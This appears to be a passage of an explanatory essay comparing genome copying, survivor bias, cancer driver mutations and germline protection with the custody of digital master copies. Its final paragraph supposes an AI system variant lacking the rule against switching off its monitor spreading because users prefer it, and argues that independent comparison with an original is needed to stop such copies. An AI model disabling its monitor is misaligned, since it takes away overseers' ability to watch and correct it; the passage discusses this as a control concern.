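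Genomes are also a sample of survivors. Every living organism descends from an unbroken line of successful copying, but well over 99% of the species that ever lived have died out, along with any genes that only they carried. Genomes therefore show that some information can last for billions of years when there are vast numbers of copies, but they give no reason to expect this of any particular text chosen in advance.

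Selection within the body can even favour damage to the genes that limit how often cells divide. A cell with one of these genes broken may multiply faster than its neighbours, and its descendants inherit the fault. De Manuel and colleagues call such changes driver mutations, which help the cell and contribute to cancer. They report that a cell in the lining of the colon gains 56 mutations a year, or about 4,500 by the age of 80.

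The body protects its genome better in the cells that pass it on than in the cells it uses from day to day. De Manuel and colleagues note that the cells that produce sperm gain single-letter mutations about ten times more slowly than neurons. Similarly, a custodian of digital files keeps a master copy apart from the working copies.

An AI system might run faster and more cheaply without the rule against switching off its monitor. If users chose which version to copy, the version without the rule could spread even if every copy were exact. Checksums would help only if someone with no stake in that choice compared the running systems with the original and could stop any that didn't match.
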